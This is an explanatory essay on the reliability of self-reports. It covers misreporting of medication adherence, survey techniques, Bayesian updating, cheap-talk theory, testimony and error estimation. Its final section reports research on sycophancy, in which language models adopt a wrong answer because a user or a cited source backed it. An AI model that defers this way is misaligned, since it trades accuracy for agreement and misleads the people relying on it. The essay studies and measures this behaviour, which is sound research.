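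People are more forthcoming about others than about themselves. *Women's Experiences with Oral and Vaginal Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* describes interviews with 102 VOICE participants in Johannesburg, few of whom admitted lasting non-use. All but two knew of other women who were not using the products, or had overheard participants talking about not using them. Such answers can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because many women may have had the same few people in mind. Women who were interviewed several times spoke more openly about their own difficulties in later interviews.

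People also changed what they said when shown evidence. The Microbicide Trials Network's *Sub-study of VOICE sheds light on trial's results and women's poor adherence* (2014) reports that researchers showed 127 former participants the results of their own blood tests. Some insisted the tests were wrong, but most explained why they had not used the products.

Deliberate overstatement also occurred outside these African trials. In *Perspectives of US women participating in a candidate PrEP study*, 28 of 130 women said in a computer interview that they had intentionally overstated their adherence when talking to the study team at least some of the time.

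### Asking better questions

Stirratt and colleagues make ten recommendations for getting more accurate answers. Five concern how to ask the question and interpret the reply, and the evidence for these is uneven.

They suggest asking about the last 30 days, because fewer people report perfect adherence over 30 days than over a shorter period. This is partly because someone who misses one dose a fortnight can truthfully report a perfect week about half the time, but never a perfect month. The question should say "30 days" because some people take "the last month" to mean the calendar month. A longer period captures more lapses, but people recall it less accurately. Garfield, Clifford and colleagues (2011), in *Suitability of measures of self-reported medication adherence for routine clinical use*, found two studies in which a general question about a month agreed better with objective measures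 than detailed questions about the last few days. Those studies changed both the type of question and the period, and another study favoured a shorter period. Garfield and colleagues conclude that the type of question probably matters more than the period.

The next recommendation is to ask for an overall estimate instead of a count. If people estimate anyway, asking for a count only makes the estimate look more exact. An overall question about taking medicines is "how good a job did you do?" In earlier work by Wilson's group, this sort of rating matched electronic bottle-cap records better than questions about frequency or percentage did, although Stirratt and colleagues mention other research in which percentages worked best.

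Wilson and colleagues tested their three best questions on 351 clinic patients and 6,485 members of a social networking site for gay and bisexual men. All three covered the same 30 days, and the researchers converted the answers to a 0-to-100 scale. The average was about 95 when people reported how many days they had missed a dose, and between 84 and 88 when they rated how good a job they had done of taking their medication. Asking for a rating instead of a number of days therefore lowered apparent adherence by around eight to ten points.

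The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, because a modest person who missed nothing may still choose the second-best rating. The rating also didn't stop people from giving the top answer, which 60% of respondents chose, compared with 58% who reported no missed days.

Stirratt and colleagues also recommend that someone other than the adherence counsellor ask the question, and that the question begin by making lapses sound normal. An interviewer might say, "Most people miss a dose now and then. How has it gone for you in the last 30 days?" Both ideas are sensible, but the review describes no experiment testing either.

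The FEM-PrEP trial took several precautions to encourage honest answers. Counsellors did not conduct the interviews or look at the answers before their sessions. Interviewers began by saying that staff understood some women might not take every pill, and they were trained not to express an opinion about the replies. The trial also asked the women to estimate their pill-taking over the four-week period. Drug levels still contradicted most reports of good adherence. Nobody knows how the women would have answered without these precautions, so they may have helped a little, but they clearly did not overcome the fear of losing a place in the trial.

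The fifth recommendation is to set a high cut-off, treating anyone who reports less than 100% adherence as non-adherent, because people who admit lapses are nearly always right. This was true in VOICE too. In a pooled analysis of more than 15,000 people with HIV, cited by Stirratt and colleagues, those who reported non-adherence by whatever cut-off the study used were 2.31 times as likely to have detectable virus in their blood. *Self-Report Measures of Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence* (Simoni, Kurth and colleagues, 2006) found that 21 of 48 studies already used a 100% cut-off. Practice is looser in programmes that give women vitamins and minerals, where *A systematic review of methodological approaches and measurement of adherence* (Kang, Britton and colleagues, 2025) found that 67% of the studies that tried to change behaviour set no clear threshold.

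A high cut-off makes better use of patients' admissions that they missed doses, but it doesn't catch patients who wrongly report 100%. It also groups someone who missed one tablet with someone who stopped a month ago, so a listener who uses it needs to ask a follow-up question to tell them apart.

### Telling a computer instead of a person

If people misreport to protect their standing with an interviewer, removing the interviewer should reduce misreporting. Stirratt and colleagues cite studies on many topics in which people reported sensitive behaviour more often to a computer than to a person. Researchers commonly treat the higher figure as more accurate. That is reasonable when people have a motive to hide the behaviour, but only a comparison with an independent measurement can confirm that the higher figure is more accurate.

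In two trials, reports of medicine use were no more accurate overall when given to a computer than to an interviewer. In the first, researchers randomly assigned children with asthma and their caregivers to a computer interview, a face-to-face interview or a paper questionnaire, while a device on the inhaler recorded actual use. Reports from all three methods overstated adherence by about the same amount. In the second, VOICE, slightly more women admitted non-use to a computer than to an interviewer, but van der Straten and colleagues found the computer results no more accurate overall.

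Other evidence favours the computer, with caveats. Garfield and colleagues describe a study in which people reported higher adherence by telephone than by computer. Only the computer version showed a line on which to mark the answer, which may explain the difference. A review of 57 studies, cited by Stirratt and colleagues, found that questionnaires and diaries agreed with objective measures better than interviews did. Overall, people seem to disclose more to a computer, but for adherence the gain in accuracy ranges from none to modest. One reason may be that privacy can make patients more willing to report missed doses but cannot help them report doses they never noticed missing.

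Language models can replace the form with a conversation. In *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools Based on Natural Language Interaction*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that turns a standard 90-item symptom checklist into a chat of five to ten minutes. They suggest that adaptive questions could make self-reports more reliable, but they evaluated the prototype by interviewing eleven counsellors and psychiatrists, not by comparing users' answers with an independent measure.

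In one example, the prototype replaces "Do you often feel nervous or easily agitated?" with a question about how the user has been reacting to stress. This is friendlier, but it is a different question. A person who feels nervous every day but copes well could answer yes to the original and sound fine in the chat, so evidence that the checklist works does not automatically extend to the paraphrase.

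A conversational assistant may also lose some of the advantage that earlier computer interviews had. A form records "I missed three doses" and shows the next question, but an assistant might respond with a long explanation of why adherence matters, which is the kind of counselling that some VOICE participants lied to avoid.

### Protecting or paying for an honest answer

Survey researchers can also make admissions safer by ensuring that nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this method, *randomised response*, in 1965. In one later version, each respondent privately uses a chance device, such as two coins. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, she says "yes" whatever the truth. Otherwise she answers honestly.

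Write *p* for the probability of a forced "yes", *r* for the true rate of the behaviour, and *y* for the share of people who say "yes". The "yes" answers come from everyone whom the coins force, plus the true cases among the rest:

y = p + (1 − p) × r, which rearranges to r = (y − p) / (1 − p).

Suppose an app asks 1,000 users whether they skipped a dose this week, and 40% say yes. About 250 of those 400 "yes" answers came from the coins, and the other 150 came from the 750 people who answered honestly. The true rate is therefore (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%.

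The result is a rate for the group, and it cannot establish that any particular user skipped a dose. Only half of the 400 people who said "yes" had skipped one. In this version a "no" does clear the person, if she followed the rules, but other versions force some "no" answers too. A company could use the method to learn how common misreporting is among its users, but an assistant could not use it to decide whether one patient needs a fourth drug.

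The coins protect respondents but add noise, so this example needs about 2.7 times as many respondents as a direct question would to estimate the rate with the same precision, assuming that people would answer the direct question honestly. People must also follow the rules, and some dislike saying "yes" to something they have not done. If 50 of the 250 people with two heads said "no" anyway, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 13%. Users also have to believe that the app cannot see the coins, which is a good reason to use real ones.

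The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards honesty instead of hiding the answer. He designed it for questions where nobody can check the truth. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

log (actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of users say that they skipped doses on purpose, and the average predictions were 20% for "yes" and 80% for "no". Using natural logarithms, everyone who said "yes" earns log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and everyone who said "no" earns log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The method pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

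This favours honesty because people can treat their own behaviour as evidence of what others do. Someone who skips doses will therefore tend to expect a higher rate of skipping than people who never skip, and to think that those people's predictions will be too low. He will see "yes" as the answer most likely to turn out more common than predicted, so he can expect to do best by answering truthfully.

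The argument needs strong assumptions. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is and update them rationally, and people with the same true answer must draw the same conclusions from it. There must be enough respondents that one person barely affects the averages. Each must also expect the others to be honest, since honesty is the best strategy only if most others are honest too.

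Even then, the payment has to outweigh whatever the person gains by misreporting. A woman who thinks she will lose free health care if she tells the truth is unlikely to tell it for a small bonus. The method also rewards sincerity rather than correctness, so the patient who has forgotten Wednesday's missed dose can get the highest score for a false report.

### From the clinic to the chat window

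People probably misunderstand, forget and estimate about as much when they report to an AI system as when they report to a person, because these errors have little to do with who is listening. A user who says that last night's backup completed may be inferring it from the schedule, much as the women in Ethiopia inferred their pill-taking from their instructions. Asking what the user saw, such as the last line of the log, would separate observation from inference better than asking whether they are sure.

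Software can ask about doses every day or let users log each one, which shortens the period they have to recall. This should reduce forgetting but does not guarantee accurate records. Stirratt and colleagues note that reports by text message also overstated adherence compared with electronic caps or laboratory measures, and in one study people answered only 48% of text messages asking about adherence.

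An anonymous user probably still wants to impress a chatbot, but less than the women in VOICE wanted to impress the trial staff they saw every month. Much depends on who will read the conversation, since a patient who expects her doctor to see the transcript is in effect answering her doctor. Other pressures on the women in VOICE have no clear equivalent, including waiting-room rumours about the products and the need to hide the products from partners. That alone makes it unwise to apply the trial's rate of misreporting to the users of an app.

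The wish to keep or obtain something may become a stronger motive for misreporting with software. The penalty for honesty was imaginary in VOICE, but with software it is often real. Under Utah's proposed screening for blood thinners, for example, admitting to unusual bruising would delay the renewal. The woman with high blood pressure has asked the assistant for advice, so she has much less reason to mislead it, though she may want to avoid a lecture. Someone answering a screening question may also be able to start a new conversation and change their answer, which a trial participant who saw the same interviewer every month could not easily do.

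## How far a report should change a belief

A listener usually has some idea of how likely a report is to be true before hearing it. If about half of patients with apparently resistant hypertension take their tablets poorly, an assistant can start with a 50% chance that the woman with high blood pressure is one of them. Her report should then change that figure. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, which depends on how many people in the opposite situation would have said the same thing.

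### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, in this case 0.25/1.25 = 20%.

Write H for "this patient is not taking the medicine properly" and R for "this patient admits to lapses". The vertical bar means "given". Then:

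P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R)

P(not H | R) = P(R | not H) × P(not H) / P(R)

P(R), the overall chance of hearing an admission, appears in both equations. Dividing one equation by the other cancels it:

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is the fraction in the last pair of brackets. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, a ratio above 1 makes H more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

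### Admissions and denials in a dementia study

Barnestein-Fonseca, Guerrero-Pertiñez and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to diagnose therapeutic adherence in mild cognitive impairment*, followed 387 people in Málaga, Spain, who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and still managed their own medicines. The researchers counted pills and asked the four questions of the Morisky–Green test, which include "Do you ever forget to take your medication?" One unfavourable answer classed a patient as non-adherent. The pill count classed patients as adherent if they had taken 80% to 110% of the prescribed doses.

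At the first visit, pill counts classed 67 patients (22.5%) as non-adherent, and the questionnaire identified 39 of them. Its specificity was 68.4%. The table below follows from these figures. Its "true cases" are the patients who did *not* take their medicine properly.

| | Admitted a lapse | Admitted none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adherent by pill count | 39 | 28 | 67 |
| Adherent by pill count | 73 | 158 | 231 |
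| Total | 112 | 186 | 298 |

The prior odds of non-adherence are 67/231, or 0.29. Among non-adherent patients, 58.2% admitted a lapse, compared with 31.6% of adherent patients, so the likelihood ratio of an admission is 0.582/0.316 = 1.84. The posterior odds are 0.29 × 1.84 = 0.53, a probability of 35%. For patients who admitted no lapse, the likelihood ratio is 0.418/0.684 = 0.61, which lowers the probability to 15%. The counts in the table give the same probabilities (39 of 112 and 28 of 186).

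These changes are modest. A doctor who began with a 22.5% estimate that a patient was non-adherent would still think a patient who admitted non-adherence was probably adherent, and would have about a one-in-seven chance of being wrong to trust a patient who admitted nothing. Barnestein-Fonseca and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that such questionnaires classify non-adherent patients correctly, since this one missed 28 of 67 such patients.

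Self-reports usually make adherence look better than measurements do, but in this study the questionnaire flagged 37.7% of patients and the pill count only 22.5%. The questionnaire also flagged more people at 12 and 18 months, though slightly fewer at six months. The questionnaire probably flagged more people overall because the two methods had different thresholds. Someone who forgets one tablet in ten would honestly admit to forgetting and still pass a pill count that allows 20% of doses to be missed. Barnestein-Fonseca and colleagues add that pill counts tend to overestimate adherence. Many of the 73 "false" admissions were therefore probably true.

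A likelihood ratio is specific to a question and a reference measure, and it can change even when both stay the same. By the 18-month visit, the ratio for an admitted lapse had risen from 1.84 to 4.15, mainly because fewer of the adherent patients admitted lapses. Only 223 people attended that visit, and the patients who stayed may have differed from those who left. The ratio can change when different people answer or when people answer differently, but a change in the base rate alone would not have altered it.

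Other questions produce much more informative answers. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (2026) compared what 19,153 participants in a US health survey said about taking cholesterol medicine with whether their listed prescriptions included a statin, the most common type. Sensitivity was 89.3% and specificity 96.5%, so a "yes" had a likelihood ratio of about 25 and would raise the same starting probability of 22.5% to 88%. People rarely forget that they are on a long-term medicine, and they have little reason to hide it. But the comparison covered only whether people were on the medicine, which is much easier to report than how many tablets they missed.

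### Why an admission can count for more than a claim

In most of the adherence studies, patients who admitted lapses were more believable than patients who claimed to have none. The formula accounts for this without assuming that some patients are more honest by nature. Nearly everyone who took the medicine claims good adherence, but many who did not also claim it, so the two probabilities in that claim's likelihood ratio are close together. Few people who took every dose say they missed some, so the denominator for an admission is small, and the ratio can be large even if only a minority of non-adherent people admit it.

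*Performance of indirect adherence measures for daily oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* compared self-reports with drug levels in 302 blood samples from 188 Brazilian adolescents taking HIV-prevention tablets. The adolescents reported good adherence for 92% of the samples with a protective drug level and 54% of the samples without a protective level. A report of good adherence therefore multiplied the odds of good adherence by 0.92/0.54 = 1.7, while a report of poor adherence multiplied the odds of poor adherence by 0.46/0.08 = 5.75. Both ratios may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on these same samples.

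| Study | Ratio for a claim of adherence | Ratio for an admission |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish dementia study, first visit | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Brazilian adolescents | 1.7 | 5.75 |
| VOICE, tablet group, face to face | 1.06 | No false admissions |

In VOICE, 11 of the 208 women who had not used their tablets admitted it, and none of the 98 users wrongly reported non-use. The raw counts give an admission an infinite likelihood ratio, which no sample of 98 people can justify. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, which lowers the ratio to about 11. With that ratio, an admission still raises the probability of non-use from 68% to about 96%.

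*Pilot evaluation of a second-generation electronic pill box for adherence to Bedaquiline*, a study of 21 patients in South Africa, gives an extreme example of an uninformative claim. Pill counts found three missed doses among 489, and patients reported none of them. Patients were equally likely to say "I missed nothing" whether or not it was true, so the claim had a likelihood ratio of 1. With only three missed doses, though, the true share of missed doses that patients report could be anywhere from 0% to about 71%.

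In the table, only the Spanish study found that admissions and denials moved the odds by similar amounts. Its question was broad enough that adherent patients could admit to trivial lapses. Incentives can also make an admission less informative than a denial. If an app offers a free replacement to anyone who says they lost their tablets, "I lost them" deserves less weight than it would from someone with nothing to gain.

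### When everyone would give the same answer

A software tool might require users to tick a box marked "I have tested the backup" before it starts a data migration. Users who tested the backup will tick the box, but so will users who skipped the test and want to get on with the migration. If every user in both groups ticks it, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the tick should not change the system's belief about whether the backup was tested.

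Economists study this problem under the name *cheap talk*, meaning statements that affect the speaker and listener only through what the listener does next. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of an employer who must place a worker, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. This can happen without anyone being unusually dishonest, and even a truthful high-ability Sally loses her credibility, because the employer cannot tell her from a low-ability Sally making the same claim.

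Most real cases fall in between, with a speaker who wants to shade the truth a little. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such a speaker can still communicate, but only vaguely. In equilibrium (where neither side would gain by changing strategy), the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. If both sides play the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better as their interests become more similar.

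In the standard textbook case, a vague report can be believed when an exact one cannot. Suppose a doctor considers it equally likely that a patient took any share of her doses from 0% to 100%. The doctor wants to believe the true figure, and the patient wants the doctor to believe a figure 10 points higher. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the doctor's belief and the figure that person wants. The doctor cannot rely on exact numbers, because if the doctor took them at face value, a patient who took 60% of her doses would report 70%. If the doctor then subtracted 10 points, she would add another 10.

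A patient has no reason to lie when she chooses between two vague answers, "under 30%" and "over 30%". A doctor who hears "under 30%" assumes 15%, the middle of that range, and one who hears "over 30%" assumes 65%. A patient at 20% wants the doctor to believe 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so she honestly answers "under 30%". A patient at exactly 30% wants the doctor to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either assumption, so she has no preference between the answers. This is why the boundary is at 30%.

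Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from MIT, gives the general rule for this case. If *b* is how far the speaker wants to exaggerate, the boundaries satisfy

next boundary = 2 × current boundary − previous boundary + 4b,

so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. In the example, the ranges are 30 and 70 points wide, and the difference is 4 × 10. If the patient wanted to look only 5 points better, there would be room for three ranges. At 25 points or more there is room for only one, which covers everything, and her answer carries no information. She gains nothing on average from wanting to exaggerate, since the doctor allows for it. Both of them just end up with vaguer communication.

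Incentives also help explain why admissions are credible. Wolitzky describes an argument that a speaker who wants to seem better than she is should be believed when she "confesses" to being in the worst position, because nobody in a better one would want to imitate her. A patient who says she stopped taking her tablets altogether is in roughly that situation.

The theory should not make listeners too cynical. It always allows an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker, knowing this, talks at random. Farrell and Rabin consider that outcome absurd between people who share a language and have compatible interests. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also note that real people lie less, and question each other less, than the theory predicts. An assistant that treated every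 motive to lie as proof of lying would therefore discard much sound information.

### Hearing the same report again

If two reports have independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the Spanish study, a patient's denial of any lapses had a likelihood ratio of 0.61, so two independent denials would give 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37 and lower the probability of non-adherence from 22.5% to about 10%. An assistant that asked the same patient ten times and multiplied the ratios would wrongly arrive at 0.2%. The errors in those answers are not independent, because a patient who has forgotten a missed dose will deny it each time.

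The correct ratio for a second report takes the first into account:

P(second report | H, first report) / P(second report | not H, first report)

If people always repeat themselves, both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio. The second answer then adds no evidence, however accurate the first was.

Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, measured how often users of a phone app for heart research gave the same answer when they answered a survey question twice, months apart. The two answers agreed for 98.5% of people asked about diabetes, 93.1% asked about treatment for high blood pressure and 92.2% asked about a diagnosed sleep disorder. The average gap was 17 weeks for diabetes and blood pressure and 35 weeks for sleep disorders. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in people's health.

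Such consistency rules out careless tapping as the main source of the answers, but it does not show that they are accurate. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes will sincerely answer "no" both times. High agreement is also likely by chance when a condition is rare. If about 6% of people say "yes", as in the group Schuetz and colleagues used for their diabetes predictions, two unrelated sets of answers would still agree about 88% of the time. The researchers also compared people's reported conditions with their reported medicines, and found 96.2% agreement for high blood pressure and 97.9% for diabetes. They acknowledge that none of these checks can rule out systematic misreporting.

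Answers to different questions can share errors too. Barnestein-Fonseca and colleagues gave their patients a second questionnaire, the Batalla test, which asks what they know about their illness, such as whether it is lifelong, rather than whether they take their tablets. Failing it had a likelihood ratio of 1.95 for non-adherence at the first visit, slightly better than the direct questions. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3.6, which would mean a 51% chance of non-adherence for patients who failed both tests. The actual combined ratio was about 2.7, so the second test still helped, but the chance was only 42%. Adherent patients failed both tests more often than they would have if the errors were independent, perhaps because a confused patient with a good routine can do badly on both.

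### How much to trust a stranger

The likelihood ratios so far have all come from studies, but an assistant also hears claims that nobody has studied, from people it knows nothing about. Philosophers have long disagreed over what a listener should do in that case.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that we trust reports because experience has taught us that they usually match the facts. He also thought that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers call his position reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global version, which requires evidence that people in general tell the truth, from a local version, which requires evidence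 about this speaker on this occasion. The contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker defends the local version.

The best argument for Fricker's view is that trust without reasons is gullibility. A reader who believes an anonymous blogger only because nothing counts against the post seems irresponsible. Her view also fits how much people's reliability varies. The same friend may be an excellent source on which music he likes and a poor one on politics, so the average reliability of all testimony would be the wrong estimate for both topics.

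Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, started from trust. He thought people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they naturally have some sense of when to be wary. We rely on our eyes without first proving that they work, and Reid saw no reason to demand more of testimony. C. A. J. Coady added in 1992 that the evidence reductionists want usually turns out to be more testimony. To check whether Alice is reliable, I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill, I may have to ask Carly. Nobody has time to confirm for themselves more than a small fraction of what they have learned from others.

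Both views have awkward cases. A three-year-old has almost no independent evidence that her parents are reliable, yet she surely learns from them. Fricker accepts this and exempts young children. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel also seems entitled to believe the answer. Critics of Reid's view imagine finding a notebook, apparently in English, dropped by visiting aliens. The reader has no specific reason to doubt it, but believing it would still be odd. A language model is closer to the child than to the traveller, because most of what it has learned about human reliability comes from things people wrote.

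The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in his 2014 *truth-default theory* that people normally believe what they hear without considering deceit. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that this habit serves people well, because most communication is honest and lies are hard to detect.

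Strong evidence shows that lies are hard to detect. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which nearly 25,000 people judged whether speakers were lying. These people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of true statements for lies, so a listener's impression that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If nine statements in ten are honest, a listener who believes every statement will be right 90% of the time, while one who judges each statement as accurately as the people in these experiments will be right about 60% of the time.

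The evidence that most people are honest is weaker. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Levine and two colleagues published in 2010, 60% reported telling no lies in the past day, and about 5% of respondents accounted for nearly half of all the lies. These are self-reports, so respondents may have underreported their lies. In other experiments by Levine's group, people almost always told the truth when it served their purposes and often lied when it did not, roughly as the cheap-talk models predict. The psychologist Chris Street doubts that people believe others by default. He argues that people who lack good clues about a speaker guess from the situation, and that most situations favour honesty.

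In the formula, the dispute concerns the likelihood ratio and leaves the base rate alone. A strict reductionist gives an unknown speaker a ratio of 1 until there is evidence of reliability. Someone who follows Reid begins well above 1 and comes down if there is reason for doubt. (This translation leaves something out, since Reid's followers think a listener may believe without calculating anything.)

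We assume, for simplicity, that speakers are equally reliable whether the truth is "yes" or "no". A speaker who is right 90% of the time then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A wary listener starts as if she had already seen a speaker be right once and wrong once, while a trusting listener starts as if he had seen the speaker be right nine times and wrong once. Both then check some of the speaker's claims and find that 60% are true.

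| Claims checked | Wary listener's ratio | Trusting listener's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

An assistant's initial level of trust matters a great deal for the first few reports it checks and hardly at all after a hundred. It will rarely have checked a particular user a hundred times, but researchers may have checked hundreds of similar people making a similar claim. If such a study exists, its findings should replace the default level of trust, which is broadly Fricker's position. If none exists, Levine's evidence supports starting from trust in ordinary conversation, when the speaker has no special reason to mislead, but not in a setting like VOICE, where most of the women had something to hide and believed they would lose their health care if they told the truth. The choice is also a moral one, because wrongly disbelieving people can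 do them an injustice.

### Estimating error rates when nobody knows the truth

The calculations above require a reference measure, or at least some checked claims. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reporter's error rates from the reports alone, as long as several reporters describe the same things. Their example used anaesthetists' judgments of whether 45 patients were fit for a general anaesthetic. Operators can use the same method to estimate the error rates of people who rate an AI system's answers.

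The algorithm alternates between two guesses. It uses a guess about the truth to estimate how reliable each reporter is, then uses those reliabilities to improve the guess about the truth:

1. For each item, start with the share of reporters who said "yes" as the probability that the truth is "yes".
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were counts, and calculate the base rate and each reporter's sensitivity and specificity.
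3. Use Bayes' rule with the new error rates to recalculate the probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In a hypothetical example, a patient, her husband and her daughter each say whether she took her tablet on each of ten evenings. The last three columns show the probability that the patient took it.

| Patient | Husband | Daughter | Evenings | Start | After one round | Final |
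|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 33% | 15% | 12.5% |
| No | No | No | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The starting probabilities add up to 6 tablets taken and 4 missed. The patient said "yes" on every evening that might count as taken, so her sensitivity is 100%. She said "no" on 2 of the 4 missed evenings, so her specificity is 50%. The husband's "yes" answers cover 4.67 of the 6 tablets taken, so his sensitivity is 78%, and his specificity is 92%. The daughter's figures are the same.

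On one evening, only the patient said "yes". The prior odds are 6/4 = 1.5. Her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and each relative's "no" has a ratio of 0.22/0.92 = 0.24. The posterior odds are 1.5 × 2 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.17, which is a probability of 15%. The algorithm has begun to give the patient's claims less weight because her relatives' reports often fail to support them.

After many rounds, the estimates stop changing. By these estimates, the patient took her tablet on 62.5% of evenings, always reported it when she did, and admitted missing it on 53% of the evenings when she did not. Each relative noticed 80% of the tablets she took and never said she had taken one when she had not. These figures reproduce the ten evenings of reports exactly, which makes them look more certain than ten evenings can justify. The reports fit equally well with a mirror-image solution in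 which "yes" means "no" and every reporter is worse than chance, so the user has to assume that reporters are mostly right.

Estimates from real data can be very uncertain. *Determining antenatal medicine exposures in South African women* compared women's own reports of medicines taken in pregnancy with clinicians' records and an electronic record, using latent class analysis, the family of methods that includes Dawid and Skene's. For antibiotics, the estimated sensitivity of self-report was 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 99.8%, so self-reports may catch nearly every case or miss most of them. For laxatives, which each source recorded for only 12 to 16 women, the estimate was 16%, with an interval from almost zero to 72%.

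More data would narrow those intervals, but it would not fix shared errors. The algorithm assumes that, given the truth, one reporter's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Suppose the daughter stops watching and asks her mother each night instead. Mother and daughter now agree on all ten evenings, and the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It rates both as perfect reporters and estimates that the patient took 80% of her tablets. The husband is still watching for himself, but his estimated sensitivity falls from 80% to 62.5%. If he starts asking his wife too, the algorithm rates all three as perfect.

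Two sources reporting on one group of people don't provide enough information to determine the base rate and the sources' error rates, even if their errors are independent. There are five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each source), but a two-by-two table of the reports supplies only three independent numbers. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved this by applying two tests to two populations with different base rates. The second population adds one unknown (its base rate) and three independent numbers, making six of each.

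Suppose two clinics compare patients' reports with pharmacy refill records for 1,000 patients each.

| Which source indicates missed doses | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 112 | 296 |
| Report only | 88 | 104 |
| Refill record only | 208 | 264 |
| Neither | 592 | 336 |

Only one solution fits all eight counts, apart from its mirror image. In that solution, 20% of patients in clinic A and 60% in clinic B missed doses. Reports were correct for 60% of the patients who missed doses and 90% of those who didn't, while refill records were correct for 80% of each group.

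Hui and Walter's method assumes that errors are independent and that each source has the same error rates in both populations. The second assumption is plausible for a laboratory test but doubtful for self-reports. If clinic B removes patients who admit to missing doses, fewer of its patients who miss doses will admit it, and the difference between the clinics will lead to wrong estimates.

Shared errors also bias this method's estimates. If the clinics replaced the refill records with a second interview, and every patient repeated their first answer, the two sources would agree perfectly. The method would then estimate that neither source makes errors and that 40% of clinic B's patients missed doses, when the true figure was 60%. Researchers can add terms for shared errors, but the model already needs all six numbers from two sources in two clinics. They would have to add a source whose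 errors have a different cause, such as a drug test, or assume how strongly the errors are correlated.

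## How language models weigh what users tell them

A language model rarely has the base rate or the likelihood ratio for a user's claim. Researchers can't directly observe how much weight a model gives a claim, so they ask it questions with and without a user's statement attached and count how often the answer changes.

### Sycophancy and reasoned belief

A model may be right to change its answer because of what a user says. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, it is showing *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The user's opinion adds almost nothing to what the model learned in training. But if the woman with high blood pressure says she took every dose, the model should think it somewhat more likely that she did, because she was there and the model was not. Believing her becomes sycophantic only when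 the model raises its confidence more than her report justifies, as if the report had a higher likelihood ratio than it does.

To separate deference from a reasonable response to evidence, *Pander Score* (2026) tests only questions where users are unlikely to know anything that the model does not, and leaves out prompts that contain new evidence. This method cannot work for self-reports, which are new evidence almost by definition. *BASIL* (2025) instead compares the shift in a model's beliefs with the shift that Bayes' rule requires. The harm from sycophancy depended on whether a model already changed its beliefs too much or too little. Sycophancy made most of the models that changed them too much significantly less accurate.

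Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that models defer to users mainly to please them. In October they tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that each model got right on its own. They added a statement backing a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user backed it than when a neutral third party did. They adopted it most often, by a wide margin, when the statement came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference.

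In one of their comparisons, the models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer when it came from a lookup tool they had called themselves. Most of the models shifted toward the wrong answer nearly as much when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. By that measure, a user's statement that a log shows a completed backup would influence most of these models almost as much as the log itself.

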